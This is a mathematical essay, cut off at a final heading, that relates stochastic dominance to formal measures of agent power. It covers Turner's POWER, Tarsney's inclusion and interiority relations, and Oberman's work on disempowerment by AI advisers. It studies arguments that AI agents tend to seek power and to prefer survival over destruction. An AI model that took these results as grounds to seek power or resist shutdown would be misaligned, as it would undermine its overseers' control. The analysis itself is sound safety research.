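# Stochastic dominance and its relaxations as models for comparing power

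## States, goals and what it means to have more power

Stochastic dominance is a method from decision theory for ranking gambles without knowing the exact preferences of the person taking them. One gamble ranks above another only if everyone in some broad class of decision makers would agree. Its relaxations rank more pairs by setting aside a few extreme decision makers or by tolerating small disagreements. Comparing power raises a similar problem, because a position that suits some of the goals an agent might have may be a bad one for others. Stochastic dominance and its relaxations can therefore serve as models for deciding when one position gives an agent more power than another.

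A ranking of this kind would help predict whether an agent with unknown goals will try to gain power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines this question for artificial agents. The ranking would also help us notice when people lose power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies this loss in people who come to rely on an AI adviser.

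### An agent in a small building

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. Earlier states and actions don't affect these chances.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with eight states, which one can picture as places in a small building. A robot starts at a junction with three exits. One exit leads straight to a dead end, where the robot stays for ever whatever action it takes. Another leads through a hallway to a kitchen and a library. The robot can stay in either room indefinitely or move between them in one step. The last exit leads through a different hallway to a parlour, where the robot can stay, and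 a balcony, from which it must return to the parlour after one step. Once the robot leaves the junction, it can never return. Every move in this example succeeds with certainty, though the model also allows for chance.

A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in each state. The agent's goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Turner and colleagues leave rewards out of their description of the environment, so that the goal can vary while the environment stays the same. The agent adds up its rewards over time, but a reward t steps away counts only γ^t as much as a reward now, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 looks roughly ten steps ahead, and an agent with γ = 0.99 roughly a hundred.

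Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, γ = 0.9, and its policy is to cross to the library and stay there. The step in the kitchen counts as 1, and the later steps in the library count as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. These two numbers, with zeros for the other six states, are the policy's visit distribution, which gives the discounted time the robot spends in each state. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states. Staying in the kitchen forever gives 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the library, while going back and forth gives about 5.26 and 4.74.

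To find the value of a policy, one multiplies the time in each state by the reward for that state and adds up the results. Let the goal give 0.3 to the kitchen and 0.8 to the library. Staying in the kitchen then earns 3, going back and forth about 5.37, and moving to the library 7.5. The optimal value of a state for a given goal is the most that any policy can earn from it, so the kitchen has an optimal value of 7.5 for this goal. (No goal makes going back and forth strictly better than both of the other policies, and an analysis can ignore it.)

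The environment thus matters only through the visit distributions the agent can achieve, and the goal supplies the weights. Oberman builds on the same fact, but uses a visit distribution that also records actions and has entries that add up to 1.

### From optimal value to POWER

Philosophers have many accounts of power, and Turner and colleagues adopt one that defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals become harder to achieve. Optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal, so its average over many goals is a natural measure of power. Taking this average requires a prior over goals, which is a probability distribution D that sets how much each reward function counts. These weights can reflect either a guess about which goal the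 agent has or a judgement of how important each goal is.

Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this average. Optimal value includes the reward for the state in which the agent already stands, and the agent has no control over that. In the kitchen example, 0.3 of the 7.5 comes from the first step, which the robot collects whatever it does next. Subtracting it leaves 7.2, the attainable value of the kitchen for this goal. The other correction deals with totals that grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every later step is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings this back to 1. The result is the measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER:

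POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is the state, R is a goal, V(s, R) is the optimal value of s for that goal, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over all goals, weighted by the prior D. For the single goal in the kitchen example, the difference in brackets is 7.2 and the factor in front is 1/9. The result is 0.8, which is the reward of the library, the better of the robot's two resting places. If rewards run from 0 to 1, so does POWER, and one can read it as the reward per step the agent can get from the next step on.

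Turner and colleagues compute POWER in their example under a prior that makes each state's reward an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The dead end has only one future, so its POWER is its average reward, 1/2. From the kitchen, the robot can choose the better of two resting places, so the kitchen's POWER is the expected maximum of two draws. The probability that both draws fall below x is x², so the maximum has density 2x, and its mean is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

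The POWER of the parlour is harder to calculate because, when the balcony has the higher reward, the robot can collect it only every other step. The result is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted robot, since only the next step matters, and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, for a very patient one. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the kitchen therefore has the most POWER, followed by the parlour and then the dead end, which is the order most people would expect.

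The same calculation gives n/(n + 1) for the best of n draws, which helps with a limitation of the measure. POWER is calculated as if the agent finds the best policy, however hard that is. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy the reader buys a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore offer a variant based on the best policy the agent knows about, and illustrate it with a patient agent in an environment with five possible final states. With uniform rewards and the same environment throughout, the agent's POWER is 1/2 if it knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

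### What the prior contributes

The order of the three states depends on the prior. Suppose the prior puts all its weight on one goal, which gives reward 1 to the dead end and 0 to everything else. The dead end then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the kitchen has a POWER of 0, because the robot cannot get from the kitchen to the dead end. Turner and colleagues point out this reversal and the matching results for other single-state goals.

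| Prior over goals | Dead end | Parlour | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | between 7/12 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward only for the dead end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward only for the parlour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward only for the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dead end can have more POWER than the kitchen even when the prior doesn't put all its weight on a single goal. If the prior gives weight w to the goal that rewards only the dead end, and weight 1 − w to the independent uniform rewards, the dead end has POWER (1 − w)/2 + w and the kitchen has (1 − w) × 2/3. The two are equal at w = 1/7. Anyone who thinks it more than one-seventh likely that the agent wants only to be in the dead end, and who otherwise accepts the uniform prior, has to conclude that the dead end gives it more POWER than the kitchen.

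Independent uniform rewards are not a neutral starting point either, because they depend on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. The states might stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. By the n/(n + 1) rule, three such states, if the agent can also stay in each of them, have a POWER of 3/4 under independent uniform rewards, more than the kitchen has. Few people would say that an agent gains power when we divide its shutdown state into three ways of counting sheep. It seems right that an agent would value all these states much alike, but this is a claim about which goals are likely, and Thorstad's point is that we cannot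 get such a claim by counting states.

People who agree on the prior over goals can still disagree about whether someone has gained power, because taking an average is a further choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms for combining a person's chances of attaining each possible goal into one measure of power. Under one of these axioms, power increases when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person's chances of attaining two equally important goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. An average such as POWER stays at 0.5, but the axiom requires an increase.

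A higher POWER also does not determine what an agent will do, which depends on the agent's actual goals as well. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, under independent uniform rewards and for a very patient agent. The action that leads to less POWER is nevertheless optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the other action is a detour. Thorstad raises a broader doubt. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person would rob a bank, since people also care about fairness and the welfare of others.

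### Rankings with gaps

A numerical measure such as POWER ranks every pair of states, though some may tie. A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Consistency means that every item ranks at least as high as itself, and that if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. Two items that each rank at least as high as the other count as equal. In a family ordered by descent, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandchildren, but neither of two cousins comes before the other.

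Oberman gives a case where power seems to have this form. One person is wealthy but housebound and another is poor but mobile, so each has an advantage that the other lacks. Leaving them unranked is different from calling them equal. If they had exactly equal power, making the wealthy person slightly richer would put that person ahead, and it plainly need not. Measuring power with a single number still means ranking one of them first or treating them as tied, and with POWER the result depends on the prior. For this reason, Oberman uses no prior and starts from comparisons that hold whatever the person wants.

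Some comparisons in the building hold for every goal. From the junction the robot can enter the dead end in one step and stay there, so its attainable value at the junction is never lower than at the dead end. The two states tie under the prior that rewards only the dead end. The kitchen and the library are equal, since from either one the robot can be in the better room at the next step. But the kitchen and the dead end are unranked, because each is better for some goals.

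The junction and the kitchen are unranked too, although the robot can get from the junction to every other state in the building. If the goal rewards only the library, the robot gets there one step later from the junction than from the kitchen. After the normalisation in the formula for POWER, the junction scores γ and the kitchen scores 1, so for a patient robot with γ = 0.99 the difference is 0.01. If the goal rewards only the dead end, the junction scores 1 and the kitchen 0. Under a rule that requires the same ranking for every goal, the loss of 0.01 counts as much as the gain of 1. This raises the questions of which comparisons of power still hold when the goal changes, and what can be done when few of them do.

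## First- and second-order stochastic dominance

In economics, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which in this section are amounts of money. A utility function u gives each amount a number for how much a person values it, and the person prefers whichever lottery X has the higher expected utility, E u(X). Knowing u is enough to rank all lotteries, but stochastic dominance uses only the general shape of u. Levy's 1992 survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, traces the idea back to 1932, but researchers did not develop it and apply it widely until 1969–1970.

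### When more is better

Let X and Y be lotteries with cumulative distribution functions F and G. For every amount x, F(x) is the probability that X pays x or less, and G(x) is the same probability for Y. X first-order stochastically dominates Y if F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. Since the probability that X pays more than x is 1 − F(x), this means that X is at least as likely as Y to pay more than any given amount.

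*Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, whose amounts we triple here to make them easier to read. X is equally likely to pay $1 or $3, and Y is equally likely to pay $0 or $2.

| Threshold x | Chance that X pays more than x | Chance that Y pays more than x |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 up to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| from 1 up to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| from 2 up to 3 | 1/2 | 0 |

X does at least as well in every row, so it dominates Y. Two other conditions are equivalent to dominance. The first is that X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for every increasing utility function u, where "increasing" means that u never falls as the amount rises. The second is that we can turn Y into X by moving outcomes only upward, in this case from $0 to $1 and from $2 to $3. Such a pairing of the outcomes of two lotteries is called a coupling.

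The lecture notes in MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* prove the equivalence for continuous distributions, and the same idea works for others. If F(x) ≤ G(x) everywhere, X has at least as good a chance as Y of exceeding any amount, so its outcome at each percentile is at least as high. For example, the median of X is at least as high as the median of Y. Replacing each outcome of Y with the outcome of X at the same percentile therefore never lowers it, and so cannot reduce expected utility if u is increasing. Conversely, suppose that F(x) > G(x) at some amount x. The utility function that equals 1 above this amount and 0 otherwise has an expected value equal to the chance of getting more than x, which is lower for X than for Y. So X can have at least as high an expected utility for every increasing function only if F(x) ≤ G(x) everywhere.

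The coupling need not match how the lotteries actually pay out. Suppose a single coin toss settles both. Heads pays $3 from X and $0 from Y, and tails pays $1 from X and $2 from Y. Y then pays more than X half the time. X still dominates Y, because a person who has to choose one of them faces only the distribution of that lottery.

First-order dominance is a partial order because it leaves two lotteries unranked whenever their distribution functions cross. The dominating lottery always has at least as high a mean, since u(x) = x is increasing, but a higher mean doesn't guarantee dominance. Arnold and colleagues point out that no finite list of comparisons between means, variances and higher moments guarantees it either.

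### Utility functions as weights on thresholds

The utility function in the last step of the proof describes the goal of getting more than x, which we can call a threshold goal. *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (2025) starts from functions of this kind because their expected utility is the chance of exceeding the threshold. The following derivation shows that every other increasing utility function is a combination of threshold goals.

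Suppose all outcomes lie between a and b, and let u′(x) be the marginal utility at x, meaning the rate at which utility rises with a little more money. The utility of an outcome z is the utility of the lowest amount plus everything gained on the way up to z:

u(z) = u(a) + ∫ₐᶻ u′(x) dx

We can extend the integral to b if we multiply u′(x) by 1 when z exceeds x and by 0 when it doesn't. Now let z be the random outcome of X and take the average. The average of the factor that is 1 or 0 is the probability that X exceeds x, which gives

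E u(X) = u(a) + ∫ₐᵇ u′(x) P(X exceeds x) dx

The term u(a) is the same for every lottery, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of the chances of achieving each threshold goal, where the weights are the marginal utilities. An increasing utility function is thus a set of nonnegative weights on goals of the form "get more than x". If u jumps at some amount, the threshold at that amount has its own discrete weight.

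For the function u(x) = x, every threshold between 0 and 3 has a weight of 1, so adding up the columns of the table gives the means, 2 for X and 1 for Y. More generally, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the total weights on the thresholds in the three rows, from top to bottom. The expected utility of X exceeds that of Y by w₁/2 + w₃/2, which cannot be negative. First-order dominance allows any weights, including a set that puts everything on a single threshold, so X has to do at least as well as Y on each threshold separately.

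Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, give the weights a further interpretation as probabilities. If we scale u to run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1, and expected utility is the probability that the lottery does at least as well as a random threshold drawn independently of the lottery. For example, a person might need some minimum amount of money but be unsure how much. Bordley and LiCalzi describe the same construction in terms of a random target. The mathematics is the same whether we speak of utilities or uncertain thresholds, so a person with given weights will choose the same lottery either way.

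### When risk also counts against a lottery

A risk-averse person would rather have the mean of a lottery for certain than play the lottery. This holds for every lottery exactly when the person's utility function is concave, meaning that marginal utility never rises as the amount grows. In terms of thresholds, a higher threshold never has more weight than a lower one, so Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe risk aversion as a belief that low thresholds are more likely than high ones.

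X second-order dominates Y if its expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every increasing, concave utility function. Unlike first-order dominance, which allows any weights on the thresholds, second-order dominance allows only weights that do not rise with the threshold. Because the condition covers fewer utility functions, second-order dominance ranks every pair that first-order dominance ranks, and some others too.

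There is again an equivalent condition on the distribution functions. For every amount t between a and b,

∫ₐᵗ F(x) dx ≤ ∫ₐᵗ G(x) dx

To see where this comes from, take a person who values every dollar up to t equally and has no use for more. The weights are 1 on all thresholds below t and 0 above, so they do not rise. By the threshold identity, the expected utility of X for this person exceeds that of Y by

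T(t) = ∫ₐᵗ [G(x) − F(x)] dx

The integral condition therefore requires X to do at least as well as Y for every capped utility function of this kind. If it does, it also does at least as well for every other increasing concave function, because integration by parts gives

E u(X) − E u(Y) = u′(b) T(b) − ∫ₐᵇ u″(t) T(t) dt

The marginal utility u′(b) is not negative, its rate of change u″(t) is not positive when u is concave, and the condition ensures that T(t) is not negative. The whole expression is therefore at least 0. (This assumes that u is smooth, but one can approximate a concave function with kinks by smooth ones.)

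Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport*, note that the integral of F up to t also equals the average amount by which the lottery falls short of t, where outcomes above t count as a shortfall of zero. If one lottery dominates another in the second order, its average shortfall is no larger than the other's at every t.

For example, let X again pay $1 or $3 with equal probability. Let Z be the same lottery with added noise, where a fair coin toss raises or lowers X's outcome by $1. Z then pays $0, $2 or $4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both lotteries have a mean of $2.

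| Threshold x | Chance that X pays more than x | Chance that Z pays more than x | Difference | Running total, T, at the end of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 up to 1 | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
| from 1 up to 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| from 2 up to 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
| from 3 up to 4 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

Neither lottery first-order dominates the other, because the difference changes sign. Someone who only wants more than $3, for example, should choose Z. But the running total of the difference never drops below zero, so X second-order dominates Z. Second-order dominance assumes that a person who puts weight on the thresholds above $3 puts at least as much on those between $2 and $3, where X has the advantage.

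### Mean-preserving spreads

The change from X to Z is a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from an outcome to both lower and higher outcomes without changing the mean. X's probability of 1/2 at $1 moves in equal parts to $0 and $2, and its probability of 1/2 at $3 moves in equal parts to $2 and $4.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered three ways in which one lottery could be riskier than another with the same mean. It could add noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome, move probability from the centre to the tails, or be liked less by every risk-averse person. They concluded that all three give the same partial order, which the integral condition describes. Comparing variances gives a different order. Suppose one lottery pays $2.50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and a second pays $1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise $6.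 Both have a mean of $2, and their variances are 1 and 4. Yet someone who values only the first dollar gets an expected utility of 0.8 from the first lottery and 1 from the second, which has the higher variance.

One step of Rothschild and Stiglitz's original proof was wrong, and Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, recounts how later authors corrected it. They had built their spreads from changes to the probabilities of four outcomes, but in 2011 Deb and Seo showed that a series of such changes cannot always turn the less risky lottery into the riskier one. Changes to three outcomes are enough. Each takes probability from one outcome and divides it between a lower and a higher one, as in both steps from X to Z. With this correction the equivalence holds, and Abe gives a simple procedure for finding the steps.

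If the means differ, a mean-preserving spread alone cannot explain second-order dominance. *Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that one can always turn the dominating lottery into the dominated one by first applying a mean-preserving spread and then lowering outcomes. Risk-averse people who prefer more money to less have reason to dislike both changes.

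The usual sources for these results are Hadar and Russell's *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects* (1969), Hanoch and Levy's *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1969), and the work of Rothschild and Stiglitz. Caballé credits Hadar and Russell, together with Rothschild and Stiglitz, with finding necessary and sufficient conditions for unanimous choice. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledge that both 1969 papers gave another proof of the link between the integral condition and the preferences of risk-averse people. Their own paper added the connection with spreads and noise, though Abe reports that they later found some of the equivalences in earlier work outside economics.

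### A million dollars against one dollar

Both orders can fail to rank two lotteries even when almost anyone would choose between them without hesitation. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare a sure dollar with a lottery that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing. They expect that everyone in any sample would choose the lottery. But the lottery doesn't dominate in the first order, because its chance of paying at least $1 is only 0.99, while the sure dollar's is 1. The sure dollar doesn't dominate either, because it never pays more than $1.

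Second-order dominance doesn't rank the lottery above the sure dollar either. Leshno and Levy give an increasing, concave utility function for which the dollar is better: u(x) = x up to one dollar, and u(x) = 1 for every higher amount. Expected utility is then 0.99 for the lottery and 1 for the sure dollar. All the function's weight lies on thresholds below $1, so the dollar would still come out ahead if the prize were a billion dollars or the risk of getting nothing were one in a billion.

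If we scale u so that u(0) = 0 and u($1,000,000) = 1, the expected utility of the lottery is 0.99 and that of the sure dollar is u($1). Someone would therefore choose the dollar only if it gave them more than 99% of the benefit of a million dollars. Such preferences are unusual but coherent, since a person might need one dollar for the last bus home and have no other use for money. Leshno and Levy accept that we can never know whether an investor with such preferences exists, but they consider the preferences too extreme to decide the comparison. They therefore propose almost stochastic dominance, which excludes utility functions of this kind.

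The second order can fail to rank two lotteries even when neither carries a chance of getting nothing. In another of their examples, one lottery pays $9, $15, $30 or $1,000,000 with equal probability, and the other pays $5, $20, $25 or $30, also with equal probability. The first lottery has both the better worst outcome and the larger top prize. But for someone who values each dollar up to $20 equally and has no use for more, the first has an expected utility of (9 + 15 + 20 + 20)/4 = 16, and the second has (5 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 16.25. The second order therefore leaves the pair unranked, however large the top prize.

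Similarly, the junction and the kitchen in the building were unranked because one was slightly worse than the other on a single goal. Compared with the sure dollar, the lottery's chance of exceeding a threshold is 0.01 lower for each threshold below $1 and 0.99 higher for each threshold from $1 up to a million.

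## Ranking states by every goal at once

First-order dominance compares two lotteries at every threshold, and we can similarly compare two states by their attainable values for every goal. In the strict power order, state s ranks at least as high as state s′ if its attainable value is at least as high for every goal. It ranks strictly above s′ if its value is also higher for at least one goal. If each state has a higher value than the other for some goal, the order leaves them unranked.

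### How closely the order matches dominance

| First-order dominance | Strict power order |
|---|---|
| Lottery | State |
| Threshold | Goal |
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | Attainable value for the goal |
| Utility function, as weights on thresholds | Prior over goals, as weights on goals |
| Expected utility | Average attainable value |

For lotteries, dominance at every threshold is equivalent to agreement among all increasing utility functions. A matching result holds for states. If s has at least as high an attainable value as s′ for every goal, its average is at least as high under every prior, because nonnegative weights cannot reverse an inequality that holds for each goal. Conversely, if s′ has a higher attainable value for some goal, a prior that puts all its weight on that goal gives s′ the higher average. So s ranks at least as high as s′ exactly when it has at least as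 much POWER under every prior.

The goals can be any reward functions, but checking those with rewards between 0 and 1 is enough. Doubling every reward doubles both states' attainable values. Adding the same amount to every reward raises both values equally, since the total discounted time is the same from every state.

The match is imperfect because thresholds have a natural order and goals don't. Anyone who gets more than $2 also gets more than $1, and second-order dominance relies on this order when it requires that the weights not rise with the threshold. Without such an order, any similar restriction on the prior over goals is a substantive claim about which goals are likely or important.

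The other difference is that an agent can adapt its policy to its goal. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 only in the kitchen and another gives 1 only in the library. From the kitchen, the robot can earn 1 per step under either goal, so the average under equal weights is 1. But under a single goal that gives 1/2 in each room, it earns only 1/2 per step. A prior over two goals is therefore not the same as one goal that combines them. With lotteries, the expected utility of a function that gives equal weight to two thresholds is exactly the average of the chances of reaching each one.

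### More goals or more futures

A state can serve every goal well only if it offers a wide range of futures. Oberman uses this idea to define power in two layers. The first is a partial order in which one state is at least as powerful as another if it offers every visit distribution that the other offers. The second consists of numerical measures, such as POWER, that never assign a lower number to a larger set of futures. Two such measures can therefore rank a pair of states in opposite orders only if the partial order leaves that pair unranked.

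Oberman notes that one state's futures include all of another's exactly when the first state has at least as high a value for every goal. Inclusion implies this ranking because the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets. For the converse, suppose the agent can bring about some future f from s′ but not from s. The futures available from s form a convex set because the agent can mix any two by choosing between policies at random. There is therefore a flat boundary between this set and f, by the separating hyperplane theorem, like a straight line between a disc and a point outside it.

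The equation of this boundary sets a weighted sum of the times in each state equal to a constant. We can read the weights as rewards. For the resulting goal, f is worth more than every future available from s, so s′ has the higher value. A state that lacks even one of another state's futures is therefore worse for some goal. (If goals can also reward actions, as they can in Oberman's model, a future has to record actions as well.)

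It follows that two states with no choices are never ranked unless their futures are identical. Gallow proves a similar result for single decisions in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). If two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. This is because some event is more likely after the first action. An agent that wants only this event prefers the first action, and an agent that wants only to avoid it prefers the second. Lotteries over money don't have this problem, because every increasing utility function favours more money. The strict power order is defined without assuming which states are good, so one state can rank strictly above another only by giving the agent more choice.

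### Why the starting reward matters

Oberman's visit distributions include the first step, which the agent spends in its starting state. The order therefore compares optimal values, which include the starting reward, rather than attainable values. The following derivation shows that such an order cannot rank any two different states in a Markov decision process with a discount rate between 0 and 1.

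Let the goal pay 1 in s′ and 0 everywhere else. The optimal value of s′, written V(s′), is then at least 1, because the agent collects 1 immediately. An agent that starts in s collects nothing until it first arrives in s′, at least one step later. From then on it can earn at most V(s′), which discounting multiplies by γ or less. Hence

V(s) ≤ γ V(s′) < V(s′)

So s does not rank at least as high as s′. If we swap the two states, the same argument gives a goal for which s′ is worse than s, so the pair is unranked.

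With γ = 0.9, a goal that rewards only the library is worth 10 from the library and 9 from the kitchen. A goal that rewards only the kitchen reverses these numbers. Even the junction does not rank above the dead end, because a goal that rewards only the dead end is worth 10 from the dead end and 9 from the junction. So although all measures of power respect the first layer, this does not help us compare different states as long as the starting reward counts.

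This does not affect Oberman's main comparison, which concerns one state under two levels of influence. In Oberman's model, a person follows an AI adviser's messages some fraction of the time and otherwise acts on a plan that ignores them. The person's power is the set of values they can guarantee for each goal, whatever the adviser says. Oberman proves that more influence never raises any of these values if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do.

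The proof shows that an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose the person used to follow the advice 20% of the time and now follows it 50%. The adviser can send its old messages with probability 0.4 and otherwise recommend what the person's own plan prescribes. The person then follows the old messages 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so any harm possible with less influence is still possible with more. Both sides of the comparison start from the same state, so no goal can favour one side merely because the agent is already there.

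### Ways to restore some rankings

One remedy is to go back to attainable value, which leaves out the starting reward. The attainable value of s is γ times the expected optimal value of the next state under the best action. Suppose that for every action at s′, the agent can produce the same probabilities of next states at s, choosing between actions at random if necessary. Then s ranks at least as high as s′, because its attainable value is at least as high whatever the agent's goal.

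A further derivation shows that this condition is necessary too. Suppose some action at s′ produces a next-step distribution that the agent cannot copy at s. By the separating hyperplane theorem, we can give each state x a number v(x) so that the average of v under this distribution is higher than under any distribution available at s. We now need a goal for which these numbers are the optimal values. Let m(x) be the highest expected v of the next state that any action at x can produce, and set the rewards to

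R(x) = v(x) − γ m(x)

Then v(x) equals the reward at x plus γ times the highest expected value of v at the next step. Optimal values are the only numbers that satisfy this equation in every state, so v gives the optimal values for R. For this goal, s′ has a higher attainable value than s.

The strict power order thus depends only on single moves, and the discount rate makes no difference. If every move always succeeds, s ranks at least as high as s′ exactly when the agent can enter from s, in one step, every state it can enter in one step from s′. In the building, this gives the same rankings as before and some new ones. The parlour ranks above the balcony because the robot can enter either place from the parlour but only the parlour from the balcony. The hallway that leads to the kitchen and the library ranks equal to both rooms. The junction and the kitchen remain unranked because the robot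 cannot enter the kitchen from the junction in one step.

Under long-run average reward, delay no longer matters. Turner and colleagues describe the agent's options in this case by its recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Rewards collected on the way to the states where it ends up spending its time do not affect the average. A state therefore ranks at least as high as any state the agent can reach from it with certainty, because the agent can go there first and then follow the best policy. The junction now ranks above the kitchen, the parlour and the dead end, but those three remain unranked among themselves.

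The drawback is that a delay of a million steps also makes no difference, and in some environments this makes all states equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) includes a result about unichain processes, in which any fixed policy eventually leads to a single set of recurring states, wherever the agent starts. The long-run frequencies available to the agent then don't depend on its starting state, so every state has the same value for every goal. For example, suppose there is a small chance at each step that someone carries the robot back to the junction. Under long-run average reward, a robot in the dead end has the same power as one at the junction, however small that chance is.

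Tarsney avoids the problem of the starting reward by using goals that concern only final outcomes. An agent moves through a decision tree, whose branches represent choices and chance events, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. Its goal is a utility function over these outcomes, with values between 0 and 1. We can treat each position in the tree as a state. A state matters only for the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can still obtain from it. The attainable value for a goal is the highest expected utility among these lotteries. Because being in a state brings no reward and delay does not reduce utility, a state ranks at least as high as any other that the agent can reach from it with certainty.

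### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney uses these sets of lotteries to define several power relations. Under inclusion, one state gives at least as much power as another if it offers all the other's lotteries, and strictly more if it also offers others. By the separating hyperplane argument, this is the strict power order for goals over final outcomes. Interiority is stricter and requires all the weaker state's lotteries to lie inside the stronger state's set, not on its edge. An agent in the stronger state can then start from any of these lotteries and move a little probability from any outcome to any other.

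For example, suppose there are three outcomes and a passive agent gets each with probability 1/3. In state A, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other two with probability 1/2 each. The agent can still get 1/3 for each by choosing at random which outcome to rule out, and it can shift these probabilities slightly in any direction by favouring some choices over others. State A therefore ranks above the passive state under both relations.

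To derive predictions from the relations, Tarsney considers an agent whose goal we do not know. The prior over goals must be symmetric, meaning that if we swap the utilities a goal gives to its outcomes, the resulting goal is as likely as the original. The prior must also give positive probability to every region of possible goals, however small, and zero probability to goals that give all outcomes the same utility. The agent chooses at random when two options are equally good.

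Proposition 1 states that if one state ranks strictly above another by inclusion, this agent is more likely than not to choose the higher-ranked state, but not certain to. The larger set contains the best lottery of the smaller set, so it is never worse, and in a tie the agent chooses each state half the time. The larger set also contains a lottery outside the smaller set, and by the separating hyperplane theorem some goal makes this lottery strictly better than anything in the smaller set. If its advantage is 0.1, changing each utility by less than 0.05 cannot remove it. A region of goals therefore favours the larger set, and this region has positive probability under the prior.

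According to Proposition 2, the agent chooses the stronger state with probability 1 if interiority holds. In the stronger state, the agent can improve on the weaker state's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This fails only if all outcomes are equally good, which has probability zero.

### The charge of triviality

It may seem obvious that an agent would prefer to have more options if they have no downside. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside, then "power is useful" is a tautology. Birthday candles with no downside are useful in this sense too, but we don't conclude that a superintelligent machine will carry them around. Gallow is criticizing a definition that depends on the agent's own ends, while inclusion and interiority don't depend on them. Tarsney still addresses the objection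 because Propositions 1 and 2 are also quite elementary.

Tarsney replies, in part, that we can learn something from the results about the sacrifices an agent will accept. If one state ranks above another by interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will run some risk to reach the better state. In the example, let the three outcomes have utilities 1, u and 0, where u is any number between 0 and 1. The passive state is worth (1 + u)/3. State A is worth (1 + u)/2, because the agent can rule out the worst outcome. Suppose an attempt to reach A fails with probability p, and failure leads to the worst outcome. The attempt is worth (1 − p)(1 + u)/2. This is more than (1 + u)/3 whenever p is below 1/3, so the agent will accept any such risk, whatever its goal.

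Tarsney also replies that the relations cover more specific goals that people have thought useful for almost any agent. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything and faces a single lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival ranks at least as high by inclusion. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can act as if it had never received it. All-purpose resources such as money may even satisfy interiority, though Tarsney acknowledges that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

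These replies answer the charge that the results are uninformative, but they don't show that agents will usually pursue power. Gallow and Thorstad both stress that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Proposition 2 guarantees only that some risk is acceptable, and in other examples the highest acceptable risk could be far below one in three. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophic risk must also show how much power agents are likely to seek.

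Tarsney also concedes that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices close off some possibilities while leaving others open. Tarsney suggests that the power relations can still be useful approximations, and compares them to Good's theorem. By that theorem, free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility, which is worth knowing even though information is almost never entirely free. Even so, it is natural to look for a ranking that covers more pairs.

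### A veto against a boost

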